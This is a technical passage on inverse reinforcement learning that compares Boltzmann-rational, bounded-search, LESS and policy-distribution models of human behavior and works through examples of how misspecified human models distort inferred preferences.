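The human data don't clearly favor either model. Jacob and colleagues tested both on a game in which one player describes a color and another has to pick it out. When they grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended color 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model identified it 82.7% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied the search's exploration rather than a temperature.

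As expected, the estimated budgets were larger for stronger chess players and in slower games. However, $\beta$ also rose with the time limit in Ortega and Stocker's puzzles, so changing the limit can't distinguish between the two accounts.

Jacob and colleagues propose a test that makes a good option harder or easier to find without changing its value. A Boltzmann rule based on true values predicts that choices will stay the same, while a limited search predicts worse choices when the good option is harder to find. The test must be applied carefully to a linearly solvable model, because the model penalizes overriding the default at every junction, which already makes complicated routes less attractive.

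Dead ends avoid this problem. Suppose one branch of a junction leads toward a distant goal and the other is a dead end. With a uniform default, a cost of 1 per step and $\lambda = 1$, the linear model predicts 6.8% wrong turns if the dead end is one step deep and 3.5% if it is ten steps deep, because entering a deeper one has a higher cost. Someone who looks only three steps ahead should show the opposite pattern, because they can see that the short branch is closed, but the long one looks as promising as the correct route.

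Increasing the reward at a distant goal would also help, provided people can settle for a nearer one instead. With only one goal, a larger reward multiplies every desirability by the same factor, so the linear model predicts no change in people's choices. When there are two goals, the model predicts that a larger reward at the distant one makes people more likely to end up there. If the distant goal lies beyond the limit of someone's search, a larger reward changes nothing unless it also leads them to search further, in which case they should take longer to decide.

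## What happens to inferred preferences when people do not follow the model?

Suppose a person reaches for a target at distance $g$, and a reach of length $u$ has cost

$$C(u) = \tfrac12u^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 9\,(u-g)^2.$$

The best reach is $0.9g$. The person aims for exactly that, but their motor noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the reach, since larger human movements are noisier. (Someone who allowed for this noise would aim slightly shorter, at about $0.891g$.)

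The linear-quadratic Boltzmann model predicts the average reach correctly, but it predicts the same variance, $\lambda/(1+9)$, at every distance. At $g=1$ the true variance is $0.09^2 = 0.0081$, so the modeler infers $\lambda = 0.081$. At $g=2$ it is $0.18^2 = 0.0324$, which implies $\lambda = 0.324$. The person therefore seems four times as random at the longer distance, even though their preferences haven't changed.

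If the modeler holds $\lambda$ at 0.081 and uses the spread of the longer reaches to estimate the accuracy weight $q$, they need $0.081/(1+q) = 0.0324$, so $q = 1.5$, although the true weight is 9. The modeler has mistaken motor noise for indifference to the target, because in the model a person who cared more about the target would scatter less. A robot that took over the task with a weight of 1.5 would stop at 1.2, whereas the person would stop at 1.8.

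Using the average reach as well reduces the error. With the effort weight fixed at 1, the full likelihood gives $q \approx 7.0$. If both weights are free, the estimates are 0.25 for effort and 2.25 for accuracy. These reproduce the average exactly but imply that the person cares a quarter as much about both effort and accuracy as they actually do. This is the same scale ambiguity between costs and temperature as before.

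### Uniform over what?

For continuous controls, the predictions also depend on which variable is uniform under the reference distribution. Suppose someone has to walk a kilometer and doesn't care whether it takes 10 minutes or 20. If the reference is uniform over speeds from 3 to 6 km/h, the model predicts that they walk faster than 4 km/h two thirds of the time. If it is uniform over durations, the model predicts that they do so only half the time, because walking a kilometer at 4 km/h takes 15 minutes.

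In general, let $v = h(u)$ be another description of the same control. A reference that is uniform over $v$ gives $u$ the density

$$p(u) \propto \exp(-C(u)/\lambda)\,|h'(u)|,$$

which is equivalent to adding $-\lambda\log|h'(u)|$ to the cost. If the walker's speeds are uniform and the modeler assumes a uniform reference over durations, the modeler infers a cost of $2\lambda\log T$ for a walk of $T$ minutes. A 20-minute walk then seems worse than a 10-minute one by $1.4\lambda$, though the walker has no preference.

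Converting the data to new units without changing the reference does not affect the comparison between candidate cost functions, because it multiplies all their likelihoods by the same factor. Changing the reference can affect the comparison, because $|h'(u)|$ then enters the normalizer and changes some candidates' likelihoods more than others.

The distortion is small when behavior is precise, because for a narrow Gaussian the extra factor shifts the mean by roughly the variance times the slope of $\log|h'|$. In the reaching example with $g=1$, a reference uniform over the logarithm of the reach lowers the average only from 0.9 to about 0.891.

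A model can have a closed form and still use the wrong reference. Modelers choose coordinates that make the dynamics linear and the costs quadratic, but those coordinates may have no special relevance to how people behave. In linearly solvable models, the reference is at least explicit, as the passive dynamics, and the KL divergence from it is the same in any coordinates.

### Counting similar trajectories

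Luce's choice rule was meant for distinct options, but a trajectory has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, illustrate the problem with two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on each side. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the probability of going left to one quarter.

Exact integration calculates this effect but does not remove it. Suppose a task has two well-separated solutions with the same minimum cost. By the Gaussian integral, the probability of ending up near each solution is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the cost at that solution. If the curvature around one solution is nine times smaller in every direction, that solution is three times as likely with one control variable and about 59,000 times as likely with ten. Those ratios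 might be right for someone who varies randomly over all trajectories, but not for someone who first chooses one of the two solutions and then a path near it.

Bobu and colleagues propose a replacement called LESS. In terms of costs, it is

$$p(\tau) \propto \frac{\exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda)}{\int s(\tau,\tau')\,d\tau'},$$

where the similarity $s$ falls off as a Gaussian in the distance between the two trajectories' features. The integral is large where many trajectories have similar features, so a group of near-copies shares roughly the probability of a single option.

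An online experiment with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check, compared the Boltzmann model with LESS. When people saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 people saw two extra paths on the right. Based on the earlier choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would choose the left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Because the group was small, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 25% to 57%, so extra paths may still have some effect. The participants chose among drawn paths, which is simpler than moving through a continuous space.

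The choice of model affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration is weak evidence of a person's preferences if many other trajectories have similar features, and strong evidence if few do. In simulations with known preferences, inference was more accurate when the robot used the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. LESS therefore improves inference only to the extent that people behave as it predicts.

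Twelve people also guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, with instructions such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues estimated the normalizer from ten different random sets of trajectories and measured how much the inferred preferences varied between sets. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model when each set had 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not when it had 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent results for the smallest sets. They suspect that a few unusual demonstrations dominated the preferences it inferred, which could make those preferences consistently wrong. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. An exact normalizer would eliminate the variation between sets, but the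 Boltzmann model would still give unusual demonstrations too much weight.

### Errors that repeat

Under the Boltzmann trajectory model, once we know a person's costs and current state, their earlier actions don't help us predict the next one. But people have habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The trajectory model still assigns high probability to the best route on the fifth day.

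Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\,\exp(-J(\pi)/\lambda),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $p_{\text{base}}$ is a reference distribution over policies. The person draws one policy and keeps it, so each action we see helps to identify the policy and predict later actions.

For the commuter with $\lambda = 5$ minutes and routes of 20 and 25 minutes, a policy is a single number $p$, the probability of taking the slow route on any day. If $p_{\text{base}}$ is uniform and $J$ is the expected time for one trip, the density of $p$ is proportional to $e^{-p}$. The predicted probability of the slow route is 42% at first and rises to 81% after four slow trips, whereas under the trajectory model it stays at 27%.

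The two models also lead to very different conclusions about preferences. Suppose we want to know whether the commuter cares only about time or likes the slow road enough to make it better overall by the equivalent of 5 minutes. If errors are independent, each slow trip multiplies the odds in favor of liking the road by $e$, so four trips make them 55 to 1. Under the policy distribution, four slow trips make the odds only 1.9 to 1, and no number of trips can raise them above 2.7 to 1, because all the trips reflect one choice of policy. (The limit is higher if $J$ covers many trips, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's definition.) An observer who treats every repetition of a habit as a new choice will be far too confident that the habit reveals a preference.

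Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The rewards were known, and the model updated its predictions during each three-minute game. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other recordings of human play.

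Much of this difference came from players standing still, which accounted for most of the recorded actions. Even a version with no information about rewards seemed to predict well, because it learned to predict that people would stay put. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, that version did poorly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the policy distribution still predicted better than both. The policy distribution also predicted people better with a reference distribution that favored nearly deterministic policies than with a uniform one. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve inference about rewards too, but they did not test this.

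### How large can the error get?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any finite set of observed continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model's in KL divergence in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value. This person has sharp spikes of extra probability at exactly the actions in the data set, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

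They also give a condition under which the error stays small. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right],$$

with both policies evaluated at $\theta^*$. The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downward by at least $c$. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the person and the model.

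With unlimited data, it is enough for the model to satisfy the condition. The estimate $\tilde\theta$ maximizes the average log-likelihood, and replacing it with $\theta^*$ lowers that average by at most the KL divergence. By strong log-concavity, the same replacement lowers it by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The resulting bound is useful for linear-quadratic models, whose log-likelihood is concave in the cost weights, because we can calculate $c$. For the longer reach, with $\lambda = 0.081$ and an accuracy weight of at most 9, $c$ is at least 0.054. The KL divergence between the person and the model is 0.81, so the bound allows an error of up to 5.4 in the accuracy weight. The actual error is 2 (7.0 instead of 9).

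The bounds can be much looser than this. Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for a person with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. In their grid tasks, which have five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound allows a divergence of up to 750 when the believed transition probabilities have a total error of 0.01. The errors they measured in simulations were much smaller, and inferred rewards were accurate when the simulated person behaved almost as the model assumed.

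In a test with human data, researchers recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and tried to infer the landing pad's position from the policy's behavior. The inferred position became more accurate as they mixed more of the imitation policy into the assumed model. This test was fairly easy because only one number was unknown and the mixing was certain to end at the correct model, which is not guaranteed when researchers improve a model of real people.

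In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that using the wrong model of a person harmed preference inference much more than the person's irrationality did. Inference was less accurate when the observer wrongly assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational than when the observer knew how the person was irrational, and this loss was far larger than the differences in accuracy between kinds of irrationality. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one.

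### Which mistakes are harmless?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which modeling errors leave the conclusions intact, assuming finite sets of states and actions and unlimited data. One model in the paper applies the exponential rule to each action's value, assuming optimal behavior afterward. Inference with this model still identifies the right optimal policies if the person has a nonzero chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. Someone who usually takes the slow route out of habit doesn't meet this condition.

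Ranking all policies correctly, including bad ones, requires stricter conditions: the model can be wrong only about the temperature, and that temperature must be the same in every state. The maximum causal entropy model has the same limitation and lacks the simple guarantee about optimal policies. In the reaching example, the temperature varies with the distance to the target, which is part of the state, so even a similar guarantee for continuous controls wouldn't apply.

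*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies the same way. It proves that with no restriction on the rewards, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can change the inferred reward by almost 1 on this scale. This applies to every model in which behavior depends continuously on rewards, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

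Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the bound from Hong and colleagues comes from how each measures error. Suppose one commuter's new road is 0.01 minutes faster than the old one, and another's is 0.01 minutes slower. The two commuters behave almost identically and have numerically close cost functions, but they rank the roads in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate reasonably object that numerical distance can be misleading, since doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any ranking. But under their own measure, a reversed ranking is a maximal error even when choosing the wrong road would waste only 0.01 minutes.

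Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is more worrying. If $\gamma_1$ is the assumed discount factor, adding $\gamma_1\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$ doesn't change the predicted behavior. But if the true factor is $\gamma_2$, this addition leaves a remainder of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(x')$, which can change behavior. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the real reward however small the difference between the two factors. They prove a similar result for small errors in the assumed dynamics.

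Limiting the candidate cost functions can rule out such cases, as long as the true one remains among them. Exact models often limit them to quadratic costs with a few weights or to costs that depend only on the current state. The robustness of these models needs separate analysis because the theorems assume finite states and actions, and Skalse and Abate's longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does not cover linearly solvable problems.

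### Is an exact wrong model easier to check?

One defense of exact models is that their mistakes are easier to find. If the normalizer is exact, a poor fit can't be due to errors in approximating it. In the reaching example, the model assumes the same variance at both distances, but the true variances differ by a factor of four. With 20 reaches at each distance, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference more than 80% of the time.

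With an approximate model, it can be hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from the theory or the computation. Laidlaw and Dragan predicted actions from their policy distribution with two methods, both using neural networks. When they reduced the number of hidden variables from 1,000 to 100, only one method got worse, and they were not sure why.

A flexible model can also fit well for the wrong reason. If we let the cost weights vary with distance, the linear-quadratic model fits the reaches perfectly, but we would infer that the person cares a quarter as much about the farther target. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, according to Skalse and Abate, that a method that learns both a person's rewards and how they pursue them from the same behavior always allows degenerate solutions if it favors simple explanations overall. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in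 separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

The defense has limits, though. If an experimenter used only the target at $g=1$, the exact model would match both the average and the variance, and the experimenter would have no reason to doubt it. Researchers can also check predictions without an exact model, as the *Overcooked* study shows. And even if the experimenter tests both distances and rejects constant noise, they can't tell from the reaches alone whether the person is noisier when reaching farther or cares less about distant targets. That requires a separate measurement of motor noise.
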